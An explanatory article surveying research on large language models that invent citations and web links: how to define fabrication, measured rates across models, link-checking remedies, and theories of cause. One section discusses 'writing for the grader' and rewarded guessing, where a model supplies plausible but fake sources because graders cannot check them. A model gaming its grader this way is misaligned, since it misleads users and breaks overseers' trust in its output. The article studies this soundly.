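# Fabricated citations and URLs as evidence of what training rewarded

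## What is a fabricated citation, and what could it show about training?

A fabricated citation is a reference or link to a source that never existed. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce one when a user asks for reading on a topic or evidence for a claim. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Auditors have since found invented references in biomedical journals and in papers at leading AI conferences. Researchers usually classify fabricated citations as hallucinations, meaning fluent but false output from a language model.

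Most writing on fabricated citations concerns the harm to courts, students and science, but they may also be informative about how developers train models. During training, developers score a model's answers and make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a habit that survives training may reflect what the scoring rewarded. A model may keep inventing papers because training rewarded references that looked right, whether or not they were real, or because it has a poor memory for references. Telling these explanations apart requires a fairly strict definition of fabrication and some knowledge of how training works.

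### Five faults, two of them fabrication

A citation can go wrong in at least five ways. Fabrication requires that the source never existed, which leaves out three of them.

| Fault | What is wrong | How to find out | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | No work with that title and those authors exists | Search databases and the publisher's site | Yes |
| Wrong details | The work exists, but the year, journal, pages or similar are wrong | Compare each detail with the database record | No |
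| Invented link | The web address never led to a page | Try the address, then look for an archived copy | Yes |
| Dead link | The page once existed and has since gone | Find the old copy in a web archive | No |
| Unsupported claim | The work exists but does not support the statement that cites it | Read the source | No |

A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, contained a clear example of a fabricated citation. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the citation, which credits John Smith and Jane Doe with an article on deep learning for avatars in a real IEEE journal. It gives a volume, an issue and page numbers, and the original also included a link and a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication. The journal volume contains no such article, and the link and DOI were also made up.

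Some references are hard to classify as either invented works or real works cited with mistakes. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked 636 references from two versions of ChatGPT. They counted a reference as real if they could find a work whose title and authors matched or nearly matched, even if the journal was wrong. Otherwise, they browsed the journal issue and searched the publisher's site before calling the work fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education research, has a sensible rule that a reference missing its authors or venue is not a hallucination if the information it does give is correct and identifies the work.

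Some fabricated citations contain real details. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, audited the reference lists of 50 survey papers on language models and found several such entries, which he calls chimeric references. Each element is plausible and some come from real publications, but together they describe a work that does not exist. One entry cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with its correct identifier on the preprint server arXiv, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who checked only the identifier would have accepted it. The entry is a fabrication under the title-and-authors rule, and İlter counted it as one.

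The count depends a good deal on where an auditor draws this line. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared references from ten models with three scholarly databases and scored each out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a record. Naser counted any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated. But 58.3% of those references scored between 65 and 79, and another model with web search checked 75 from that band and confirmed 71 as real. Only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, reported the faults separately. They classed about 7% of 2,736 references as fabricated but found every detail correct in only 49%, so a single figure for "citation errors" could have been either 7% or 51%.

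*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines a non-resolving URL as a web address that returns an error or cannot be reached. It calls the URL stale if a web archive holds an old copy and hallucinated if no archived copy exists. The hallucinated label is an inference, since archives miss some pages.

Unsupported claims differ from fabricated citations in that the source is real but doesn't support the claim. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort incorrect citations of real sources into nine categories, which include reversing a finding and applying a result about Twitter to all social media. People made such errors long before chatbots. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical papers that put the total rate of quotation errors at about a quarter. In *Zero-Cost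 Detection of Fabricated Citations*, a checking procedure for dissertation examiners, Ali and Elawady (2026) rank these errors at the hardest of three levels of detection, because someone or something has to read the source and judge what it supports. Unsupported claims are therefore poor evidence about a model's training, since people make them so often and identifying them takes so much judgement.

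### How a model learns to answer a request for papers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot without web search for five papers on corrosion in suspension bridge cables. The chatbot has to write the references from what it retained from training.

Training starts with **pretraining**. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as the sum, over all the tokens, of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ). Here uᵢ is the token to predict, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the parameters. Text from the web and journals includes many reference lists. The model can learn from these that initials go with surnames,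 that a year comes next, and that papers about bridge cables appear in certain journals. It can also memorize some references in full. The formula measures the probability the model assigns to the text, and it has no separate term for whether a paper exists.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering it. Given the request about bridge cables, it might produce more questions of the same sort. In **fine-tuning on examples**, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers teach the model to respond by training it further on requests paired with good answers. If some of the examples are requests for five papers followed by tidy lists of five, the model learns to answer in that format.

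In **reinforcement learning** (RL), the model writes its own answers, often several to the same request. Each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct list. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on RL, explains that the method reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one that it never makes. If every answer the model writes about bridge cables contains five titles, RL cannot reinforce an answer that gives three and admits to knowing no others.

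The **grader** is whatever does the scoring. It can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model instead. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers can also use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly and award a score such as +1 or −1.

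These graders differ in how well they can check a list of papers. A program with access to a bibliographic database could look up every title, and so could a person with enough time. An LLM judge that receives only the question and two answers cannot. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied four models in that position. They chose between scientific answers with citations but could not open the sources, while the human raters whose choices were compared with theirs could. It is mostly unknown which kind of grader scored such requests for a given commercial model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of public information about how developers build their systems as the main gap in the evidence on that subject.

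Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a **reasoning trace** or chain of thought. In the bridge cable example, a trace might list candidate titles, express doubt about a year, and settle on five titles. Researchers can read the trace for signs of what the model took to be true or false. Because the model generated this text too, it is evidence of how the answer came about but not a complete record.

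### Why citations are useful evidence

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) proposed invented references as a "model organism" for hallucination research, like the fruit fly in biology. Their experiment resembled the bridge-cable example. They asked models for five existing references on each of 200 computer-science topics, then searched Bing for each title in quotation marks. They counted a title as hallucinated if the search returned no results. Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with the Bing labels on all 100, and the other three agreed on 99 each.

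Whether a paper with a given title and given authors exists is a yes-or-no fact, and anyone with a good database can usually check it. Few questions about a model's answer can be settled so clearly. Helpfulness, for example, is a matter of degree. Even trained annotators differ over how a citation misrepresents its source. On two samples, Liu and colleagues' annotators reached agreement scores of 0.63 and 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

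A failed search doesn't prove that a citation is fabricated, because the search itself can be at fault. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in his survey papers were untraceable. In November he withdrew the figure and put fabrications at 0.14%, or 13 references out of 9,012. Most of the original result came from his software, which had garbled references while reading them from PDF files. He now never treats a failed lookup as evidence that a work does not exist.

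It is easy to look up whether a source exists, but a grader without a database can judge only the form of the reference, and invented references tend to be well formed. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes author lists that recombine real-sounding surnames from the right field, and titles attributed to plausible venues that never published them. Walters and Wilder found the same kinds of formatting errors in real and invented references, and only 2% of the invented articles were attributed to a journal that did not exist.

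The form of a reference does give some evidence of whether it is real. Naser trained a classifier on the text of references, without checking them against a database. Its AUC of 0.876 means that it would rank a random hallucinated reference as more suspect than a random verified one about 88% of the time. "Et al." appeared in 22% of the verified references and in 5% of the others. A grader might pick up cues like these, but they are tendencies across thousands of references, and a tidy entry with two authors may still be real.

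Training could reward references for being real or for looking real. Most references are both, but an invented one only looks real. A grader that looks up the title has grounds to mark the answer down, but one that counts citations, like the grader Sahoo and Shenk built for legal answers in *Better Call Reward*, has no basis for doing so. A fabricated citation could therefore tell us about the grading as well as the model, although a model might also invent references for reasons unrelated to any grader.

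### Three explanations

Suppose the chatbot lists three real papers on bridge cables and then two that do not exist. There are three main possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is **memory error**. The model recalls the form of references better than their content, and fills the gaps with what usually goes there. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining leads to false statements even when the training text contains none, partly because some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them.

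**Rewarded guessing** attributes fabrication mainly to later training. On this account, the model is unsure and guesses because guesses were graded higher than admitting that it did not know or could not supply a source. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank. If wrong answers aren't penalized, the student should always write something.

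On the third account, **writing for the grader**, the model supplies plausible sources because it represents that the grader will accept them without checking. Rewarded guessing does not require this, since reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit without the model representing anything about who scored it or what the scorer could check. No published study appears to have directly tested whether beliefs about the grader cause models to invent citations, so the case for or against this account has to rest on inference from related experiments.

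All three explanations can hold at once. The model may fail to recall a fourth paper on bridge cables, may have learned in training that full lists score better than short ones, and may represent that nobody will look up the titles. The mixture could also differ between models, or between references and links in the same model. The grader may therefore have contributed even if memory is shown to fail, and showing that the grader rewarded guesses does not establish that the model had any idea what the grader could see.

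## How often do models invent references and links?

Published fabrication rates range from about 6% to 95% of references. Some of that spread reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from the topic, the wording of the request and the rule for deciding that a reference does not exist. Links need to be measured separately because most systems that supply them can search the web and copy an address from a page they have found.

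### References written from memory

Later studies usually start from two figures in Walters and Wilder. In 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the UK economy, at the level of a first-year composition course. Across the 84 reviews, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Having a link did not make a reference more likely to be real, since 18% of the invented references included one, compared with 5% of the real ones. In 2024 Chelli and colleagues asked models for references for medical systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question. According to Rao and colleagues, who survey this earlier work, GPT-4 invented 28.6% of these references and Google's Bard invented 91.4%.

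In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 13 models from 13 companies. Each request named one of 40 fields of computer science and a representative paper, and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references. Software extracted 331,809 references from the answers and searched for each title in a computer-science bibliography, Google Scholar and the open web. A reference counted as invalid if the search found no title more than 90% similar. Half of the references were invalid, with rates ranging from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The rate was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.9% for GPT-5. The checking seems sound, because Xu and colleagues looked up 400 of the rejected references by hand and reached the same result for 392.

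These rates are probably high partly because the prompt required exactly the stated number of references and forbade explanations, apologies and empty lists. A model that could recall only six relevant papers still had to list the full number. For this reason, Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate of how often people meet invented references in ordinary use.

Naser gave ten models slightly more freedom, telling them to cite only papers they were confident existed but still asking for at least eight. Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave only 3,555 references, while the eight models outside the GPT-5 family each gave between 6,802 and 8,952. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5 models to cite only when confident. If so, GPT-5-mini's low rate would be due as much to selective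 citation as to accurate recall, but the audit cannot separate the two effects.

Naser's overall rates may understate how often the models fail without help. In part of the audit, the models were told to choose five papers from a supplied list, which left little to invent. When they had to recall papers unaided, 74.1% of references failed the matching test after requests for recent work and 55.0% after requests for seminal work, compared with 41.7% across the whole dataset.

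### Why one model can have several rates

Several models appear in more than one study, so we can see how much the fabrication rate varies for roughly the same model. Two small studies are useful for this comparison. In *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Misra and Udandarao (2026) checked about 50 references per model by hand. McCavitt and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a guideline on hip fractures, and Bernstein and colleagues followed up on their work.

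| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, strict matching | Naser, looser matching | Other studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% | about 21% (Misra and Udandarao) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% | |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | | | 7.1% (Bernstein and colleagues) |
| GPT-4o mini | | 45.3% | 16.7% | 7.9% (McCavitt and colleagues) |

Even the ranking of models changes between columns. DeepSeek V3.1 does far better than Llama 4 Maverick in the first column, slightly better in the second and slightly worse in the third. The GPT-5 row combines results from two set-ups. Xu and colleagues used the API, while Bernstein and colleagues used the consumer version of ChatGPT, where browsing may have helped.

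The second and third columns contain the same references and differ only in definition. Lowering Naser's cut-off from 80 to 65 shrinks the range for the ten models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. Most references between the two cut-offs seem to be real, so the figures at 65 are probably closer to the rate of outright fabrication. They may still be a bit high, because 8 of 75 references Naser sampled from below 65 were also real.

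In medical studies, too, the rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) covers neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of brain injury and disease. It found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's matched no real publication. These made up 39% and 68% of the output it classed as hallucinated, which also included real papers cited with wrong details. Counting both kinds of error gives rates of about 69% and 74%.

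The reported rate also depends on whether a study counts references or answers. If each reference has a 10% chance of being invented, independently of the others, an answer with five references has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of containing at least one invented reference. A study that counts answers could therefore report a rate about four times as high as a study that counts references, for the same model.

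### Topic, age and the wording of the request

Differences in definition don't explain all the variation, because rates also vary widely within a single study. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders that differ in public familiarity and research maturity. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28–29% of those on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Naser found rates of 26.6% for language processing and AI, where papers are mostly free online, and 50.1% for structural engineering, where many require subscriptions.

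Xu and colleagues found a similar spread inside computer science, from 28.8% for computational linguistics to 80.2% for digital libraries. DeepSeek V3.1, their best model overall, ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. The prompt partly caused at least one extreme result. Grok 4 Fast scored 100% in artificial intelligence, and a manual check showed that it had assembled most of those references from the example papers in the prompt.

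The age of the cited work also matters. In Xu and colleagues' data, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. But the models supplied those dates, and they may tend to give invented papers recent years. Naser's comparison of recent with seminal work is better evidence, because the topics stayed the same and only the request changed. All ten models did worse on recent work, by between 12 and 24 percentage points. Some of the recent papers may have come out after the models' training data ended, and others may have appeared in it only a few times.

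Repeating the request gives a more direct sign of what a model remembers. Naser ran each prompt three times. References that a model gave in at least two runs matched real papers 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared in only one run. Real papers that a model has learned well tend to recur, while invented ones change from run to run. This pattern fits memory error, but it doesn't explain why a model invents a paper when it cannot recall a real one.

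How often models invent references depends heavily on the wording of the request. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open-weight models 900 questions about US federal cases, scientific papers and medical papers. Nine of the models had training beyond pretraining. When these nine were given only the question, an estimated 34% of their answers contained at least one invented citation. The rate rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two academic citations. It was about 45% when the prompt asked for a long, thorough answer without mentioning sources, so answer length explains only a minor part of the rise.

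The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Naboulsi found that the checking software had accepted too many references as real and corrected for it; without the correction, the 74% would be 57%. Part of the rise also comes from models citing more, which gives them more chances to invent something. When the models were told in a further prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, 32% of answers contained any citation, down from 67% when they were simply asked for citations. These models were fairly small by current standards, and Naboulsi draws no conclusion about commercial ones.

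Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, tested commercial systems (Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot). Like Naboulsi, they found that stricter citation requirements went with more invalid or inconsistent references. With looser prompts, the systems more often made unsupported claims. The study adds a little support for Naboulsi's result, but it doesn't give a usable rate of invented references because it covers only 36 documents and "inconsistent" references can include real papers with wrong details.

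Naser concludes that requests for citations are the sole cause of fabrication, because none of 3,030 answers to prompts without such a request contained a formal reference. But those prompts explicitly told the models not to cite papers. The result shows that models obey that instruction, but it doesn't show what they do when a prompt neither requests nor forbids citations.

A model may invent more when asked for citations because training taught it to fill every slot, or because it is following the instruction as well as it can. Naboulsi accepts that instruction-following alone could explain the prompt effect. The experiment does show that the same gap in a model's memory can lead to very different amounts of fabrication, depending on the prompt. A good account of fabrication therefore has to explain when models fill the gap as well as why the gap exists.

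### What web search does for references

Web search largely solves the problem when the user already has a particular paper in mind. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 real papers. They asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a structured format that many scientists use for reference lists. The models made up 1.8% of the details and got every detail right in 50.9% of the entries. Most of the mistakes were omissions, such as a missing issue number. Only 14 of the 2,793 entries took three or more details from another paper.

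These rates are not comparable with those for references from memory, because a model given the title of a real paper has little need to invent one. The study does show that familiarity still matters when models can search. The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though they searched for more than 97% of the recent papers. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the models rely heavily on memory, but slow indexing of new papers could also be a cause. The quality of the search tool clearly matters too, since Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.4% on recent papers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 54.7%.

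Xu and colleagues also turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning together when they asked models for whole lists of references. The average rate of invalid references changed little, from 52.7% to 54.8%, but GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This is poor evidence that search does not help, because they controlled these settings through a third-party service and could not use each company's full search system. Some of the models may have searched badly or not at all.

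### Links from systems with web search

Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 medical study by Wu and colleagues in which models without search gave valid web addresses only 40–70% of the time. Rao and colleagues then examined how often systems that can search give invalid links. They collected answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese from ten commercial systems and tested the 23,269 links in those answers in three steps.

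1. Software pulled every web address out of the text of the answers.
2. It contacted each address to find the non-resolving links. It did not count code 403, which means that the server refuses access, because publishers often send it to automated visitors.
3. It looked up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of web pages, to separate stale links from hallucinated ones. A saved copy from any date was enough to make a link stale.

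The share of hallucinated links is the share that did not resolve minus the share that were stale. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links did not resolve and 6.6% were stale, so 3.5% were hallucinated.

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
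| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Deep research agents search many times, read what they find and write a long report. Rao and colleagues pooled the two agents in the table and found that 10.7% of their links were hallucinated, against 4.8% for the eight ordinary search systems. Gemini's agent dominates the pooled rate because it supplied nearly three-quarters of the links, at 113 per question. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary systems, so deep research does not necessarily lead to more invention. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only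 pages it has visited, but they could not check this without access to its internal design.

Four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o search and the smaller version of each) produced about 109 broken links between them, none of which had an archived copy. About 60% of the broken links from the two Claude models did. A system that retrieves real pages should return some that have since disappeared, so Rao and colleagues take the lack of archived copies as a sign that the OpenAI models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. That is plausible, but the form of the links could also explain it. If a system adds a tracking tag to an address, for example, an archive lookup might fail for a page that did exist.

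The range of 3–13% applies only to these ten systems. Rao and colleagues excluded 13 others, mostly for lack of reliable data. Three of those had apparent hallucination rates of 100%, which suggested they had not searched the web at all. The range may therefore leave out some of the worst cases.

A second dataset is much bigger but less informative about invention. Rao and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields, and collected 168,021 links. Of these, 8.2% did not resolve, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. However, the links came from the search records attached to each answer, not the answer itself. Many are probably pages that the search tool returned, and the differences between fields may mostly reflect how fast pages move or disappear.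 If ordinary search results are broken this often, a broken link alone is weak evidence that a model invented it.

### Is 3–13% a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, but their test does not justify this. Because the archive is incomplete, the test counts a real page as invented if it vanished before anyone saved it. They acknowledge that missing copies inflate the hallucinated count, but list this among their reasons for calling it too low.

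A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Let N be the share of links that do not resolve, S the share that are stale, and c the fraction of real but vanished pages that the archive holds. The share of invented links is then

N − S/c

and the published figures assume that c = 1. OpenAI's deep research agent gives some idea of how low c could be. Even if it had invented nothing, so that all of its broken links were once real, the archive would still hold 6.6/10.1, or about 65%, of them. Suppose that c is 65% for every system. The invented share then drops to half a percent or less for OpenAI's agent and both Claude models. For Gemini's agent it drops only from 13.3% to 10.5%, and for the four OpenAI models without stale links it does not change.

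The bottom of the range is therefore unreliable, but the top is fairly reliable. This assumes the archive covers every system's sources equally, which may not be true because coverage varies across languages and parts of the web. If the archive had saved unusually few of the pages Gemini's agent cited, the agent's figure would fall further.

Other errors also inflate the count of broken links. A server that receives too many automated requests may reject them, and the test then treats the link as broken. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unclear links from the second dataset in a real browser. Of the links that had returned a "too many requests" code, 99% were live. Where the connection had failed, 22% were live and another 31% led to a working site that blocked access. Most of the first group were Reddit pages, which Rao and colleagues had already counted as live in the main results,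 so errors in that group had a limited effect.

Some errors are in the direction that Rao and colleagues claim. They left out every link that returned code 403, which made up between 6.6% and 17.0% of links in the second dataset, depending on the model. In the browser test, 16% of the sampled 403 links opened as normal pages and 84% led to a paywall or some other block. Rao and colleagues count both groups as "not dead". But a paywall shows only that the publisher's site is running, and the article may never have existed. An invented address can also lead to a site's home page, or to an error page that returns the code for a normal page. Nobody has measured the net effect of these errors, so the published rates could be too high or too low.

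### Letting models check their links

Rao and colleagues also tested a remedy, an 83-line program called urlhealth that checks links. It labels a link "live" if the page loads, "dead" if the page is missing because the link is stale, "likely hallucinated" if the page is missing and the link appears to be made up, and "unknown" otherwise. They let three models use the program on 435 of the expert questions to check their links and replace bad ones before giving a final answer.

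With a link-checking tool, the share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude typically went through four rounds of checking, while Gemini, which had to search first and check afterwards, never took more than two. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, benefited much less. It kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still not live.

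These reductions are impressive, but they were measured with the same program that the models consulted while writing. It labelled between 10% and 20% of the links "unknown", and it cannot determine which of those are real. In the earlier browser test, 11% of a sample of unknown links were dead. The results are also somewhat less favourable in a breakdown of all the links the models proposed, with 1.8% of GPT-5.1's labelled as likely hallucinated. And a live link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim.

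Even so, these three models could supply working links for most of their citations once they could test them, so a lack of ability does not fully explain the original failures. The test requires a short program and an internet connection, and a developer could use it to score links during training.

### Models from the second half of 2026

No published measurement appears to cover a model released in the second half of 2026, so current rates are unknown. The newest systems in the studies above include Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Naboulsi published in November 2026 but tested older models.

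Naser's comparison of successive models gives mixed evidence on whether fabrication rates have fallen. OpenAI's rate dropped from 45.3% for GPT-4o mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini. Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5, and from 19.2% to 22.8% under the looser matching rule. Naser could not determine the cause. One suggestion is that Anthropic may not have tested citation accuracy while developing the newer model, in which case nobody there would have noticed the change.

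## Would models invent references even if no grader had ever rewarded it?

Models would almost certainly still invent references. A **base model** has only been through pretraining, so no grader has ever scored its answers, yet at least one base model invents references about as often as the version trained further to follow instructions. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open-weight models for references on 50 computer-science topics and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI of each reference. The nine included the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-30B. In lists of 15 references, the base version got 32.5% of titles and 10.3% of author lists right, compared with 34.4% and 9.1% for the instruction-trained version.

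Both versions had to fill in the same five fields for every reference and could not decline. The comparison therefore suggests that later training had little effect on the model's memory, but it cannot show whether that training made the model more willing to guess.

### Likely parts, false whole

A model writes a reference from left to right, choosing each token to fit the topic and whatever it has already written. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole reference is

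P(authors) × P(title | authors) × P(journal | authors, title) × …

where the bar means "given". Nothing in this product requires the parts to come from the same paper. Suppose a reference has four parts, and each has a 70% chance of matching the real record if the earlier ones do. Each part is then more likely to be right than wrong, but the whole reference is right only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time.

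Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing. When asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, GPT-4.1 supplied a paper that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of the surnames in the citation seem to come from one real study, the start of the title from another and the journal from a third.

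Links have the same problem, but worse. Once a model has written "https://www.", its pretraining strongly favors completing the address, because people rarely publish half of one. The site's name is easy to remember, but the string of numbers after it often isn't, and one wrong character is enough to break the link. The model cannot delete what it has written. It could add a warning afterwards, but links in ordinary text seldom come with one.

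A model may also stick to an error that it could recognize in another setting. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* describes a case in which GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9677 is not prime, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677.

When asked separately, GPT-4 recognized that 13 is not a factor, so *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) attributes the false calculation to consistency with the earlier answer. Kalai and colleagues give less weight to this explanation because any speaker produces one word at a time. They trace the errors to the task of matching the distribution of language.

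### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues' claim about error-free text needs proof, because a model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting its training text. Pretraining aims to produce a good model of language, and neither of these would be one.

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it writes something in E. They then use the model as a judge in a yes-or-no problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of the texts the judge sees are valid samples from the training distribution, and half are random errors from E. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the judge is wrong in a fraction err_iiv of cases, then

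err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is tiny for references, since false combinations of authors and titles vastly outnumber real ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof looks at the judge's two kinds of mistake:

1. The judge accepts some errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it must sometimes write them.
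2. The judge rejects some valid texts. The training distribution then puts some probability below the threshold, and a calibrated model puts the same total there. Valid texts can absorb at most |V|/|E| of it, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest falls on errors.

Valid texts and errors each make up half of the judge's cases, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

Pretraining should keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change. So where the judge does badly, a base model can avoid errors only by being badly calibrated.

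The judge does badly on facts that follow no pattern. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the **singleton rate**, the share of training examples whose question comes up exactly once. They build on an estimator due to Alan Turing, in which the share of things seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If many papers come up once, many others probably never came up at all, and the model cannot know who wrote those. With a probability of at least 99%,

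err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million answers to the question "Who wrote this paper?", and 20 million of them are about papers that come up only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. If every question has at least 10,000 plausible wrong answers, the second term is at most 0.0002, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) would then get at least 18.5% of such questions wrong. If δ were 0.05, the minimum would be 13.5%.

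The 20% here is a share of training examples, not of papers. If the 100 million examples covered 10 million papers and 20% of the papers came up once, the singleton rate would be only 2% and the bound about half a percent. Kalai and colleagues are loose about this distinction in their own illustration, where they write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

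The theorem also assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. References fit this only partly. A paper's title gives some clue to who wrote it, because researchers tend to stay in one field. A request for five papers on bridge cables also has many right answers, so a model could name only famous ones. But a base model imitates people's reference lists, which include obscure papers. People rarely write in those lists that they have forgotten a source, so the model has few examples of this to imitate when it can't recall one.

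Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable after later training, because a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise reply "I don't know". They argue that hallucinations persist because of the way developers grade models.

### Models remember the papers they met most often

If poor memory causes fabrication, models should do best on papers that appeared often in their training text. Outsiders cannot count those appearances for a commercial model, so Niimi used citation counts instead. GPT-4.1 supplied five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, and Niimi checked all 100 by hand. Of these references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched real papers but had wrong details, and 17 matched nothing.

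Among the real papers, the similarity between the generated reference and the true one had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. On a fitted curve, the shift towards reliable recall started at about 90 citations. Near-perfect recall started at 1,248, the lowest citation count in the near-perfect group. Both thresholds are rough, since they come from one model and about 80 papers.

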